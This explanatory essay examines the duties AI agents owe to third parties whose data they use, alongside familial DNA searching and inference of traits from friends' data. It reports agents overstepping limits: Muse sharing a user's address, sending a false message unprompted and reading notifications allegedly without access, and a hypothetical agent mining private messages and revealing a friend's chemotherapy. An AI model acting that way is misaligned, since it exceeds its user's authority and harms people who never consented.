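# What AI agents owe to people whose information they use without consent

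## Who are the third parties, and how does an agent come to hold their information?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone by using tools, accounts or devices, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. It takes a step, checks the result and picks the next step, and it can keep working while its user is asleep. To book a table or clear an inbox, an agent needs access to the user's mail, messages and calendar, and often to a means of payment. These accounts also contain other people's information. A mailbox holds messages that others wrote, and an address book is almost entirely about people other than its owner. Few of them are likely to know that an agent is reading their information. Moral philosophy, privacy law and computer science all bear on what the agent, its user and the company behind it owe to these third parties.

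The question became a practical one for many people in the autumn of 2026. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported for the Associated Press in October that downloads of Muse, the agent Meta had launched the month before, had soared, and that OpenAI had released a competing line of "always on" helpers called dots, which plug into ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives figures as of October 1. Three weeks later, *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which also put seven-day retention in the US at only 30%. Downloads therefore overstate use considerably, and the 3 million weekly users are the better guide. Neither figure includes the people who exchange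 messages with those users. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to someone's inbox or texts also reads messages from friends and relatives, whether or not they consented.

### Terms

The principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows and whose goals it serves. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word similarly, for a user whose objectives, authority or resources the assistant should represent or act upon. A third party is anyone else whose information the agent uses or whom its actions affect. A bystander is a third party whose image, voice or presence the agent's sensors pick up. Personal data is information about a person whom the holder has identified or could identify. It includes much that isn't secret, such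 as a phone number, a free Saturday or a dislike of fish.

A person can become a third party even if the agent holds no interesting facts about them. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to Grantham-Philips, Muse made a deal, gave out Robb's home address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived late at night, all without Robb's knowledge. He later learned that Muse had shared the address because he had granted it an "always allow" permission. The case mainly concerns Robb's privacy, but it also affected the buyer, who went to a stranger's door at night relying on a false message that no human had written.

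Meg Leta Jones, a professor of communication, culture and technology at Georgetown University, gave the magazine Dazed the usual conditions for consent, which must be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable". Consent is specific when it covers a stated use and not whatever else the holder later thinks of. It is informed when the person knows what will happen to the information, and freely given, or voluntary, when they could have refused without unreasonable consequences. It is revocable when they can withdraw it and doing so has an effect. Philosophers disagree about why consent matters so much, but these four conditions will serve as a checklist.

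Jones thinks technology companies' consent requests usually fail at least a couple of these conditions, even for the people they ask. A prompt that appears when an app wants to use the camera or location is a better kind of request. It helps the person holding the phone, but the other people in a photograph don't see it.

### A weekend trip for five

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to book a cheap weekend by the sea in March for herself and four friends, Tom, Ines, Karim and Joan. She has connected her mail, messages, calendar and contacts to the agent, and she lets it write to people and pay deposits.

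The agent starts with the group chat. Tom has written that he can do any weekend but the last, and has posted his date of birth because the ferry company asks for it. Ines has not answered, but a year ago she shared her calendar with Ruth so that they could arrange lifts to choir practice, and it lists a hospital oncology unit every third Thursday. The agent concludes that she is having chemotherapy and rules out the weekend after an appointment. Karim has said he will come if it isn't too expensive. The agent searches his name and finds a private message from two years ago in which he asked Ruth for a loan and mentioned a debt collector. It concludes that he is in debt, lowers the price ceiling and looks for a house whose owner accepts instalments. Joan has not replied, so the agent takes her number from Ruth's contacts, finds her public profile and reads there that she is vegan.

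The agent then books the 20th and tells the group it chose that date because the 13th would be too soon after Ines's treatment.

| Friend | What the agent reads | What it infers | What it stores and sends | What the friend agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Free weekends and date of birth, in the group chat | Nothing he did not write | Keeps the date of birth and sends it to the ferry company | Ruth's using it to book this trip |
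| Ines | Hospital appointments, in a shared calendar | She is having chemotherapy | Keeps a note of the treatment dates and mentions the treatment to the group | Ruth's seeing her calendar, to arrange lifts |
| Karim | An old private message about a loan | He is in debt | Keeps a note on his finances and asks the owner of the house about instalments for one guest | Ruth's knowing, in confidence |
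| Joan | Phone number in Ruth's contacts, posts on the web | She will probably come | Keeps her diet on file, and gives her number to the owner and her diet to a restaurant | Ruth's having her number; she has not said yes to the trip |

Tom comes nearest to valid consent, since he gave one fact for one purpose and nobody forced him. Whether he was informed depends on whether he knew that an agent would do the booking, and on what he would have assumed about its memory if he had known. It is less clear that he could revoke his consent. He can delete his message, but Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" what an agent has already seen, and Bagheri was speaking of the user's own data, over which the user has some controls. OpenAI lets users ask for the deletion of personal information, and Muse lets them delete their message history,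 but Tom is not the user. He would have to ask Ruth, and he would first have to know that the agent might have kept his information.

None of the other three agreed to what happened. Ines let Ruth see her calendar to arrange lifts to choir, and Karim told Ruth something he had presumably told few others. Joan posted her diet on the web, and it's debatable how far a public post permits later uses of it, but she had not even accepted the invitation when the owner of the house received her number.

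Ruth would probably have done much the same if she had planned the weekend by hand. She knows that Ines is ill and that Karim is short of money, and a considerate friend would choose a date Ines can manage and a price Karim can afford without a word to anyone. So the complaint against the agent cannot be only that it used the information. But Ruth would have worked from memory. She would not have gone through two years of private messages to settle a budget or left a note under Karim's name on a company's computer, and she would have known not to mention the chemotherapy. The agent may also be wrong. The appointments may be those of Ines's father, whom she drives to hospital, and Karim may have paid everything off last year. If either mistake is in a stored note, the agent will repeat it when planning the next trip.

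There are also more than four third parties. Karim's old message may name the brother who lent him money first, and Ines's calendar includes her children.

In *Privacy is a Collective Concern* (2019), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that privacy is not just a personal matter, because "data is rarely used on an individual basis". She thinks this is missed both by people who say they have nothing to hide and by people who guard their data against hackers and unscrupulous companies. If she is right, Ruth's tap on "allow" settles what the agent may do with her side of the correspondence, but not with Karim's, since he never gave her the authority to decide that for him.

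### Five routes

Users tell the agent some of this information directly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, and can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. Remembering them is considerate, but it also gives the agent a small record of the friends' health and religion, since people avoid foods for both reasons. In this case, at least, a person who knows the friends has chosen what to share.

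No such choice takes place when the agent reads connected accounts. A user who grants access to a mailbox also grants access to everything anyone ever sent to it. Bagheri gave the example of an agent with access to a credit card, which takes in the whole transaction history within seconds. Even the user may not know how far the access reaches. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including text messages, though he had never given it that access. Meta's spokesman said the integration is "entirely opt-in" and requires the user to turn on two separate settings. As Grantham-Philips reports it, the dispute is about whether Aten gave permission and leaves out the people who had been texting him.

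Meeting recorders, wearable microphones and headset cameras capture whoever is nearby, and Meta says Muse is coming soon to its AI glasses. If Ruth wore a pair to the dinner where the five friends first talked about a trip, her agent might have a recording of Karim's remark about money.

The agent can also look people up. Meta has said that Muse learns about a user and the people the user deals with from what the user shares and from "public information". The agent learned about Joan's diet this way. Unlike a fact in a mailbox, a fact on the web was published by the third party or someone else, though that person is unlikely to have had a stranger's booking software in mind.

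The last route is inference, in which an agent draws a conclusion about a person from other facts, including facts about other people. Ruth's agent inferred that Ines was having chemotherapy from a clinic's name and an interval of three weeks. Chen and colleagues describe agents with access to a personal archive doing the same thing, combining details scattered across messages, calendars and documents into sensitive conclusions about people the user knows. In the other routes, somebody disclosed the information, so one can at least ask what they meant to allow. One can't ask that about an inferred fact, because nobody disclosed it, and it is hard to see what Ines could have refused, short of never sharing a calendar.

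In practice, the routes overlap. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes a hypothetical case in which an agent applying for a credit card needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting. It has information, from a passing mention or old texts, that the user's mother has the number and usually answers the phone, so it calls her. She never installed the agent or consented to its modelling her. The facts about her are trivial, and the agent obtained each one innocently, but together they make her a convenient source.

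### What the research has counted

Chen and colleagues have made the broadest survey so far of how assistants built around one user come to involve other people. They searched five scholarly databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 3,470 unique records. They read 237 papers in full and kept 48, then added ten through Google Scholar and citation searches, for a total of 58. Each study had to concern an assistant based on a large language model and ordinarily organised around a single user. At least one other person had to be involved in the assistant's operation, with a traceable link to some risk that the study had either demonstrated or only argued for.

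They counted "risk instances", the smallest traceable cases of this kind, and found 118. The study's own evidence supported 94, and the other 24 rested on argument or illustration. Somebody had built or tested a remedy for 32 instances. Another 70 had only proposed remedies, and 16 had neither.

The reviewers made 123 assignments of people to roles, because one instance can involve several sorts of people. They classed 100 as direct involvement and 23 as indirect. Eight of the indirect assignments were people whose information turned up in somebody else's assistant, as Ines's and Karim's did. The other 15 were people whom sensors had captured or who were exposed to what the assistant said or did. Indirect involvement made up less than a fifth of the assignments, but that share may not reflect how much of the problem it accounts for.

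The first problem with that reading is its classification. The 100 direct assignments include 41 recipients and interlocutors, people who dealt with the user through messages or actions that the assistant mediated. If Ruth's agent writes to Karim about the deposit and he answers, he belongs in this group, even if he believes he is writing to Ruth. He is still not the agent's principal. Adding the 41 to the 23 brings third parties to 64 of the 123 assignments, slightly over half. The largest remaining group is the 56 co-users and collaborators, who work with the assistant themselves.

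More important, the counts reflect what researchers chose to write about. They do not measure how often harm happens or how bad it is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. One study supplied eight of the instances, and instances from the same study are not independent of each other. Within a study, the reviewers merged repeated examples of the same risk, so a slip seen in a single laboratory conversation and a flaw affecting every user of a product would each count once. Their coding scheme does not record severity, so an assistant that mistakes one speaker for another counts the same as one that works out a friend's illness. A study in which an assistant handled other people's information without trouble would not have qualified for the review, so there is no denominator for calculating a rate. The search also left out legal cases and industry reports, where some complaints from third parties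 would probably appear.

Studies probably also find few cases like that of Ines and Karim, however common they are. People who share an assistant can see when it shows one of them the other's prompts, and a researcher can interview them about it. Karim cannot see the note on his finances, so to find such cases a researcher has to build an artificial mailbox or get access to a real one. The review lists only six of the 58 studies under information about non-users.

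## What did the dispute over familial DNA searching show about relatives who never consented?

Ruth's agent had information about Karim's brother and Ines's children because someone close to them had written something down. People can be exposed through DNA databases in much the same way, when a cousin they may never have met sends a saliva sample to a testing company. Police have used relatives' DNA to look for suspects since the early 2000s, so lawyers, geneticists and legislators have argued about people exposed by somebody else's data for much longer than AI agents have existed.

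The dispute covers two techniques. Familial DNA searching looks for partial matches in a police database of DNA from people who have been arrested or convicted. A partial match may point to a relative of the person sought. Investigative genetic genealogy identifies a person by finding distant relatives in a consumer DNA database and building family trees. The people in that database were curious about their ancestry.

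### Partial matches in police databases

A police DNA profile covers a small set of places on the genome, called markers, where a short sequence of DNA letters repeats several times in a row. It records the number of repeats at each marker, which varies from person to person. Profiles use 16 to 27 markers, depending on the country (Glynn, 2022, *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One*); the United States uses a core set of 20. Everyone has two values at each marker, one from each parent.

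When police find DNA at a crime scene, they first search the database for a profile with the same values at every marker. If there is none, a familial search looks for profiles that share more values with the sample than chance would explain. A parent and child share at least one value at each marker, barring a mutation, while full siblings may share two, one or none.

Software ranks the candidates by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the two profiles if the people are, say, parent and child, divided by the probability if they are unrelated. Suppose the crime-scene profile has the values 12 and 15 at one marker and a man in the database has 12 and 17. The ratio for that marker is 1/(4p), where p is the frequency of the value 12 in the population. If p is 0.05, the ratio is 5, which favours kinship, but if p is 0.4, the ratio is about 0.6, which counts slightly against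 kinship because so many unrelated people also have a 12. The software multiplies the ratios for all the markers to get the overall score.

A familial search compares twenty DNA markers, which are enough to identify only close relatives. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *Should we be making use of genetic genealogy* (2020), written to advise the British Home Office, says that such a search can at best find parents, children and siblings. Investigators may add a test of the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons almost unchanged, but cousins in the male line share it too, so the test can mislead. Rohlfs, Murphy and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Relatives on the Efficiency and Error Rate*, simulated California's procedure and found that it seldom mistook an unrelated person for a parent, child or sibling. The risk of mistaking half-siblings and cousins who shared the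 Y chromosome for these closer relatives was substantial, and such a mistake could send detectives to the wrong branch of a family.

British authorities approved 120 familial searches from 2012 until the ethics group reported, but the searches resolved only nine of the cases. Other methods resolved another 14. The group mentions a general success rate of about 20%, but the searches' own rate was 7.5%, and it comes close to 20% only if one includes the 14 cases that other methods resolved.

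### Dense profiles and family trees

Consumer DNA tests read roughly 600,000 to a million points where people commonly differ by a single DNA letter. These points are close enough together to show stretches of DNA that two people inherited from the same ancestor. Geneticists measure these stretches in centimorgans, a unit of genetic distance, and more distant relatives share a smaller total. Genealogists usually ignore stretches below 7 centimorgans because many of them are false matches.

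The total amount of DNA two people share does not establish how they are related. According to Glynn, second cousins share about 229 centimorgans on average, but the amount ranges from 41 to 592, which overlaps with the ranges for third cousins and great-aunts.

An investigation begins when a laboratory reads a crime-scene sample in this way and someone uploads the result to a genealogy database. The database lists people who share DNA with the unknown person and estimates how closely each is related, but does not show their genetic code. A genealogist identifies the best matches and uses birth, marriage and death records to trace their families back to an ancestor they share with the unknown person. The genealogist then traces that ancestor's descendants to find someone of the right sex and age who lived in the right place. To confirm the identification, police must obtain a sample from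 that person, sometimes from a discarded cup or tissue, and compare it with the crime-scene profile using the ordinary police markers.

Much of the narrowing from a pool of relatives to one person depends on non-genetic facts. In Scientific American's *How to Identify Almost Anyone in a Consumer Gene Database*, the geneticist Yaniv Erlich describes how age, sex and place of residence could cut a pool of 850 relatives to about 15. The journalist Peter Aldhous used the method to try to identify ten anonymous volunteers among 1,500 BuzzFeed employees. He identified six in about 60 hours, four through genealogy and two from their likely ancestry. He was uncomfortable with how much he had learned about people's private lives in the process.

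Parabon, a company that traces families through DNA for American police, reported that its cases averaged about 24 hours of work and $5,000. Most of that time is spent reading records and profiles, which an AI agent could do much faster. If the price has kept anyone from tracing families for trivial reasons, that protection is unlikely to last.

### How many people does one upload expose?

Suppose a person has n detectable cousins and a share f of the population is in the database. The chance that a given cousin is absent is 1 - f, and the chance that all n are absent is (1 - f)^n. The chance of at least one match is therefore

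1 - (1 - f)^n.

*Cryptic Distant Relatives Are Common in Both Isolated and Cosmopolitan Genetic Samples* uses a model to estimate that a person has, on average, 7.5 first cousins, 38 second cousins and 190 third cousins. Nearly all the first and second cousins, and about 170 of the third cousins, share enough DNA with the person for a test to detect.

| Relatives counted | n | Chance of a match if f = 0.5% | Chance of a match if f = 2% |
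|---|---|---|---|
| All third cousins | 190 | 61% | 98% |
| Detectable third cousins | 170 | 57% | 97% |
| Detectable first, second and third cousins | 216 | 66% | 99% |

A database that includes one person in fifty can be used to trace nearly everyone through relatives. Each person who uploads a profile makes about 216 cousins traceable, along with parents, siblings and children, and few people could name even half of these relatives.

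The cousin counts assume 2.5 children per couple in every generation, all of whom survive to have children themselves. The formula also assumes that each cousin is in the database independently of the others. But relatives often test together, and a database with five members of one family and none of another will produce fewer first matches than the formula predicts. People of European ancestry in the United States are also over-represented, so f is higher for them and lower for nearly everyone else.

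Erlich and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2018, using 1.28 million profiles from MyHeritage, a testing company where Erlich was chief science officer. According to Glynn's summary, about 60% of searches would find a third cousin or closer and 15% a second cousin or closer, and a database covering 2% of a population would give 99% of that population a third-cousin match. The last figure agrees with the table but only weakly confirms it, because it is also a projection from a model.

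The 60% figure is a better test of the formula, which does worse on it. Scientific American puts the number of Americans of European descent at 140 million. If all 1.28 million profiles belonged to that group, f would be about 0.9% and the formula would predict 86%. It gives 60% only when f is a little over 0.4%. With that lower share, it gives about 18% for second cousins and closer, near the 15% that Erlich and colleagues reported. The cousin counts may therefore be roughly right, and the database's effective coverage about half what its size suggests. Consumer databases have grown since then, and by July 2022 the four largest had over 41 million profiles between them, though police may search only a small part of these.

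### What had the people in the databases agreed to?

The dispute over consent began with the case that made familial DNA searching famous. Between 1974 and 1986 one man, whom the press named the Golden State Killer, committed a long series of murders, rapes and burglaries in California. Police considered more than 8,000 suspects before arresting Joseph James DeAngelo in April 2018. They had uploaded crime-scene DNA to GEDmatch, a free site that two hobbyists set up so that customers of different testing companies could compare results, and found about 20 people who appeared to be the killer's third or fourth cousins.

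The public heard that account at first. According to *Non-Law-Enforcement Database Searches*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, the decisive matches came from MyHeritage, and this became public only after the case ended. According to The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out* (2023), the genealogist Barbara Rae-Venter had not told MyHeritage about the search, though an FBI lawyer had approved it.

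Experts disagree about whether the GEDmatch upload broke the site's rules. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group says it did, because anyone uploading DNA had to declare that it was their own, that they were the donor's legal guardian, or that they were "otherwise authorised". Glynn says it breached no terms. "Otherwise authorised" is vague enough that the police could have believed it covered them. But the site's founders were shocked to learn of the search, so its users are unlikely to have expected it.

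In May 2018 GEDmatch changed its terms to allow searches for violent criminals and unidentified bodies. A year later it made an exception for an assault in Utah that the terms did not cover, and many users protested. GEDmatch then opted everyone out of police searches and asked those who were willing to opt back in. By October 2019 about 181,000 of its more than one million users had done so. FamilyTreeDNA, the other large company that allows police searches, included its American customers unless they opted out, and an estimated 96% stayed in. The two sites' users probably don't differ that much in their views of the police. Most seem to have kept the default setting, so both figures are poor evidence of what users wanted.

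Opting out of police searches did not reliably protect users' profiles either. Hackers broke into GEDmatch in July 2020 and briefly made all 1.45 million profiles visible to police searches, though only 280,000 users had opted in. A Florida judge had already granted a detective a warrant to search the whole database. The Intercept found that several prominent genealogists knew how to make GEDmatch's comparison tool display profiles whose owners had opted out. One genealogist, questioned in a mock trial at a professional conference, said she had done this "maybe up to a dozen" times.

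The FBI also seems to have broken such limits. After the murder of four students in Idaho in 2022, it compared DNA from a knife sheath with profiles in GEDmatch and MyHeritage. The Star's *To identify suspect in Idaho killings, FBI used restricted consumer DNA data* (2025) reports that this appears to have violated a Justice Department policy restricting investigators to databases that warn their users about police searches. Within days the FBI had the name of Bryan Kohberger, who later pleaded guilty.

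In February 2025, Judge Steven Hippler ruled that the uploads had broken no law and had not violated Kohberger's constitutional rights, Fox News reported. A company's terms of service are not law, so in that court, at least, a promise to users that police would not search their profiles did not protect the suspect. Such a promise would be even less likely to protect a cousin who had never been promised anything.

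### What happened to relatives who had done nothing?

Before investigators identified the Golden State Killer, they wrongly suspected a 73-year-old man in Oregon because of his daughter's record on an amateur genealogy site called Ysearch. Hers was among the records that matched a rare trait in the killer's DNA. The warrant described the match as "the closest match ever seen", the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, and a judge let investigators swab the man's mouth.

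His daughter told KQED that she disliked that investigators had thought "my dad was the bad guy", and that the family was angry that the FBI had not told them about the sample. They felt better once they learned there had been a warrant. She was glad that the test had ruled out other people in the family tree, and she thought that someone who had done wrong did not deserve protection. The family seems to have minded the secrecy at least as much as the search.

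Michael Usry became a murder suspect because of his father's DNA. In 2014 police in Idaho Falls were looking for the man who had murdered 18-year-old Angie Dodge in 1996. They found a partial match in a genealogical database, and a court ordered its owner, Ancestry, to reveal whose it was. The profile belonged to Usry's father. Usry was about the right age, so police obtained a warrant for his DNA, which cleared him. In 2019 police used genetic genealogy, which relies on relatives' DNA, to find another man, whose own DNA did match. A court then exonerated Christopher Tapp, who had spent some twenty years in prison for the murder.

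Usry was under suspicion for about a month, but mistakes can do far more harm. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forensic Investigative Genetic Genealogy* (2024), Erin Murphy, a New York University law professor who co-wrote the California simulation, described a man whom police wrongly arrested after a genealogical lead in a 25-year-old case. He spent three and a half years in jail and lost his job, and his wife died while he was there. No one knows how common such errors are, because nobody has to report them.

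Relatives can also expose each other's data when the police are not involved. In 2023 attackers got into about 14,000 accounts at the testing company 23andMe by trying passwords that had leaked from other sites. Many of the account holders used a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives, and through it the attackers collected information about some 6.9 million people. These people were customers who had agreed to let relatives see their details. Using a unique password did not protect them, because the attackers reached their information through a relative's account.

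23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a non-profit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought most of the business. Customers' genetic data was among the company's most valuable assets. Customers who disliked the sale could delete their profiles, but relatives without accounts had nothing they could delete, even though the customers' profiles partly described them.

### Should a relative have a say?

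The first argument for searching is that it has solved crimes. A public tally to December 2023 lists 651 criminal cases and 318 perpetrators. At the workshop a few months later, Glynn said genealogy had identified a perpetrator in more than 1,000 cases. No law requires most police forces to report their use of the method, so any total is uncertain.

Max (2026) reports in *A Bronx rape went unsolved for 20 years* that a judge sentenced Jancys Santiago in September 2026 to 25 years in prison for raping a college student more than two decades earlier. Prosecutors called it the first conviction by a New York jury in a sexual assault cold case that used genetic genealogy. The police had started from the profile of one of Santiago's distant relatives.

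Critics can fairly ask how many of these crimes police needed a consumer database to solve. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group points out that DeAngelo's brother had a criminal conviction. If the brother's profile had been in the American police database and California had run a familial search, police could have found DeAngelo years earlier without using anyone's ancestry test. The group also attributes part of the American success to a backlog of rape samples that no laboratory had analysed. Neither point helps with cases that ordinary methods cannot solve, and neither would have been a good reason to stop looking in the case of the woman in the Bronx.

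Ray Wickenheiser, who directs the New York State Police crime laboratories, gave a different defence at the workshop. He argued that nobody has a right to privacy in DNA left at a crime scene, and that people may do what they like with their own DNA, including helping the police. On this view, a woman who uploads her profile is like a witness. Her brother cannot legally stop her from describing what she saw, and he has no right to have his relatives shield him.

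This argument is persuasive for a guilty brother, but it doesn't address the man in Oregon or Usry, who were both innocent. The comparison with a witness is also weaker than it looks. Unlike a witness, who knows what she is saying and whom it is about, someone who uploads a profile gives evidence about more than two hundred cousins, most of them strangers, for any later case in which their DNA turns up.

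Murphy called the consent model a fiction for a related reason. The people who consent are in the database, but the search is meant to find someone who is not. Natalie Ram, a law professor at the University of Maryland, told The Intercept that she would accept using volunteers' DNA to identify the volunteers themselves if they gave informed, voluntary consent. But she said that even if a person breaks off contact with a brother, his DNA will still reveal information about that person. "You can't consent for another person," said Jennifer Lynch, general counsel of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

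It doesn't follow that a relative should have a veto. If each of 216 cousins could forbid an upload, hardly anyone could take a consumer DNA test, and an adopted woman looking for her mother would need permission from people she could identify only by taking the test. A single guilty cousin could also block everyone else. Ram's and Lynch's arguments show that one person's consent cannot authorise every use of what that person's DNA reveals about others, but they don't establish what could. Refusing all use until everyone agrees would also harm third parties such as Christopher Tapp.

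Ruth's agent raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Ruth cannot consent for Karim either, but she could not run her life if everyone who had written to her had to approve each search of her mailbox.

Public support does not replace consent, though people sometimes offer it as a substitute. A majority can approve a policy without having agreed to bear its burdens, which are heavier for some families than for others. Christi Guerrini of Baylor College of Medicine told the workshop that over 90% of a representative American sample supported genetic genealogy for finding violent criminals, and about half supported it for non-violent crimes. The British ethics group worried that such American surveys might be biased, but even accurate surveys would not show that relatives had consented.

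In familial searching they fall mostly on families whose members already have police records. By one estimate, the US national police database holds profiles of 8.6% of African Americans and 2% of white Americans. For someone with five close relatives, the formula above gives a 36% chance that at least one is in the database at the African American rate and 10% at the white rate. Both figures are probably too high, because arrests cluster in families, but they give an idea of the gap. Innocent black people are much more likely than innocent white people to be searchable through a relative, and any past bias in arrests extends to relatives the police never arrested.

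Consumer DNA databases have the opposite skew from police databases, since most of their customers have European ancestry. Some defenders of genealogy searches therefore see them as a partial correction. These searches do spread the exposure more evenly, but victims may benefit less when their attackers come from groups that rarely buy the tests.

### What safeguards did governments adopt?

The main sets of rules restrict what police may do with relatives' information, but none requires the consent of everyone in a family tree. They require consent mainly when police want a relative's own DNA.

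| | US Justice Department policy, 2019 | Maryland law, 2021 | UK practice for familial searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Unsolved murders and sexual assaults; other violent crimes that pose a continuing threat | Murder, rape, serious sexual offences and acts that pose a continuing threat | The most serious unsolved crimes |
| What must come first | A failed search of the police database | A failed search of the police databases and, usually, of other reasonable leads | A failed search of the National DNA Database |
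| Approval | No judge required | A judge | A national strategy board |
| Taking DNA from a relative | Informed consent, unless police have a warrant | Written and recorded consent; after a refusal, a judge may allow covert collection | A new sample, if police want a Y-chromosome test |

The federal policy is the weakest of these. It is internal guidance, so breaching it does not make a search unlawful, and it does not cover state and local police working without federal funding, who handle most cases. *New DOJ Policy Gives Genealogy Website Users Weak Privacy Protections* objects that the policy requires databases to notify their users but does not require them to obtain informed consent, and that its limits on searches will depend on how prosecutors interpret "a substantial and ongoing threat". Montana and Utah have joined Maryland in passing laws on when and how police may search, but most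 states have no such law.

A rule limiting searches to serious crimes needs careful drafting. American police have used genealogy to identify nearly 40 women as the mothers of newborn babies found dead, often decades earlier. In the cases the New York Times reviewed, prosecutors charged most of the women with murder. Some of the women said the baby had been stillborn. The British ethics group said the definition of eligible cases should prevent prosecutions of this kind.

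The last-resort rule exists because police should not search hundreds of innocent people's connections if one ordinary test would do. For an agent planning a holiday, the equivalent of that test is a question. Ruth could ask Karim what he can afford, and he could answer without mentioning the debt collector.

Maryland's law goes furthest, and Murphy, who would have preferred a ban, praised both the law and the process that produced it. Police may search only databases whose users have received explicit notice and given express consent, and they may not test a sample for a predisposition to disease. When a case ends, the court must order the DNA samples and genealogical data destroyed, including data about people who turned out not to be the source. Defendants and convicted people can ask a judge for a search that might clear them. The state publishes yearly figures, but no one does so for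 the country as a whole.

British police have run familial searches since 2003, but the strategy board approved only 17 in 2018/19. In 2020 the ethics group advised against using consumer databases unless an independent body found existing methods inadequate, and it wanted legislation on storage and deletion first. It also doubted that informed consent could be a sufficient legal basis, because consent may not be "freely given" when the data may reveal health and family matters about many other people. Sweden, by contrast, had reported success with genealogy in its casework by the time Glynn wrote in 2022.

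Protecting relatives' privacy can also shield a search from scrutiny. When Kohberger's lawyers asked how the FBI had found him, Idaho prosecutors refused to hand over the family tree, partly because it named "hundreds of innocent relatives". The FBI had built the tree despite the relatives' privacy, but prosecutors cited that privacy as a reason to keep the defence from checking whether the search had followed the rules.

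Murphy described much of the existing self-regulation as "the fox guarding the hen house", and the fact that genealogists looked at opted-out profiles supports that criticism. Maryland makes unauthorised disclosure and wilful failure to delete data criminal offences. It also lets people sue for at least $5,000 per violation if someone wrongly collects, keeps or discloses their genealogical information. This gives relatives a claim of their own, whatever the person who uploaded the profile agreed to, but they can use it only if they find out that police hold their information.

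## How much can be learned about a person from other people's data?

A cousin's saliva sample can reveal information about a person because relatives inherit some of the same stretches of DNA. Friends resemble each other more than strangers do, keep each other's phone numbers, and write about each other, so a person who has disclosed nothing can still be fairly easy to describe. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models understand interdependent privacy, gives the example of a social media app that collects information about the friends of anyone who installs it.

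### Friends as evidence

Sociologists call people's tendency to associate with others like themselves homophily. People choose friends who share their interests, friends influence each other, and neighbours and colleagues have a lot in common before they meet. The cause hardly matters for prediction, because if people with some trait have more friends with that trait than other people do, a person's friends are evidence of whether they have it.

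Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose 5% of a population has a trait, such as a religion or a political allegiance. Each friend of a person with the trait has a 20% chance of having it too, compared with 4% for each friend of a person without it. Joan, from Ruth's group, has never told anyone whether she has the trait, but a company has data on ten of her friends, and three of them have it.

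Before anyone looks at the friends, the odds that Joan has the trait are 5 to 95. Each friend with the trait multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.04, which is 5. Each friend without it multiplies them by 0.80/0.96, or about 0.83. The new odds are therefore

(5/95) × 5³ × (0.80/0.96)⁷ ≈ 0.0526 × 125 × 0.279 ≈ 1.84,

which is a probability of 1.84/2.84, or about 65%. The estimate has risen thirteenfold without a single fact from Joan.

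The calculation assumes that, given whether Joan has the trait, learning that one friend has it doesn't change the probability that another does. This is often false, because a person's friends tend to know each other. Suppose the three friends belong to one family and either all have the trait or all lack it. They then count as one piece of evidence, so the odds go up by a factor of 5 instead of 125, and the estimate is only about 7%.

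| Friends with the trait, out of 10 | Estimate if all ten are independent | Estimate if those with the trait count as one friend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 23% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 92% | 8.1% |

Most real groups of friends probably fall between the two columns. A program that ignores the overlap will print 65% in either case, and readers couldn't tell from that number that it rests on one family.

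Even when the independence assumption holds, the method misses most of the people who have the trait. If 50 of 1,000 people have the trait and everyone has ten friends, about 16 of the 50 will have three or more friends with the trait, and so will about 6 of the other 950. A list made by this rule would have about 22 names, 16 of them correct, and would omit 34 people who have the trait. That is too inaccurate for a census, but it would be good enough for an advertiser, or for someone who wants to harass a minority and doesn't much care about wrongly targeting six people.

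The trait also has to be one that friends tend to share. If people with a certain illness have no more friends with it than anyone else does, each friend multiplies the odds by 1 and the company learns nothing. Ines's calendar contained evidence of her chemotherapy, but her friendships provide none.

In an early demonstration on real data, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the university's network (Jernigan and Mistree, 2009, *Gaydar*). The percentage of a user's friends who identified themselves as gay men was strongly correlated with the user's own sexual orientation. A logistic regression, which converts that percentage into a probability, predicted orientation well. The study covers one campus in the early years of Facebook. It also had to learn from people who had stated their orientation, though such a prediction could most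 harm those who have not. The method may be less accurate for them if their friends differ from the friends of people who are open about it.

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2019) uses more than 30 million posts by nearly 14,000 Twitter users to estimate the highest accuracy any method could reach in predicting the next word a person would write. The posts of a person's contacts alone were enough to reach 95% of that accuracy, and the posts of eight or nine contacts were as useful for prediction as the person's own earlier posts.

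These figures describe a theoretical ceiling on how well a person's words can be guessed, and any two people who write in English share many words. They don't mean that someone can work out 95% of a person's life from nine friends. The study supports the narrower claim that much of what can be predicted from a person's posts can also be predicted from their friends' posts. Someone who deletes an account therefore removes less information than they might expect.

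### People who never joined

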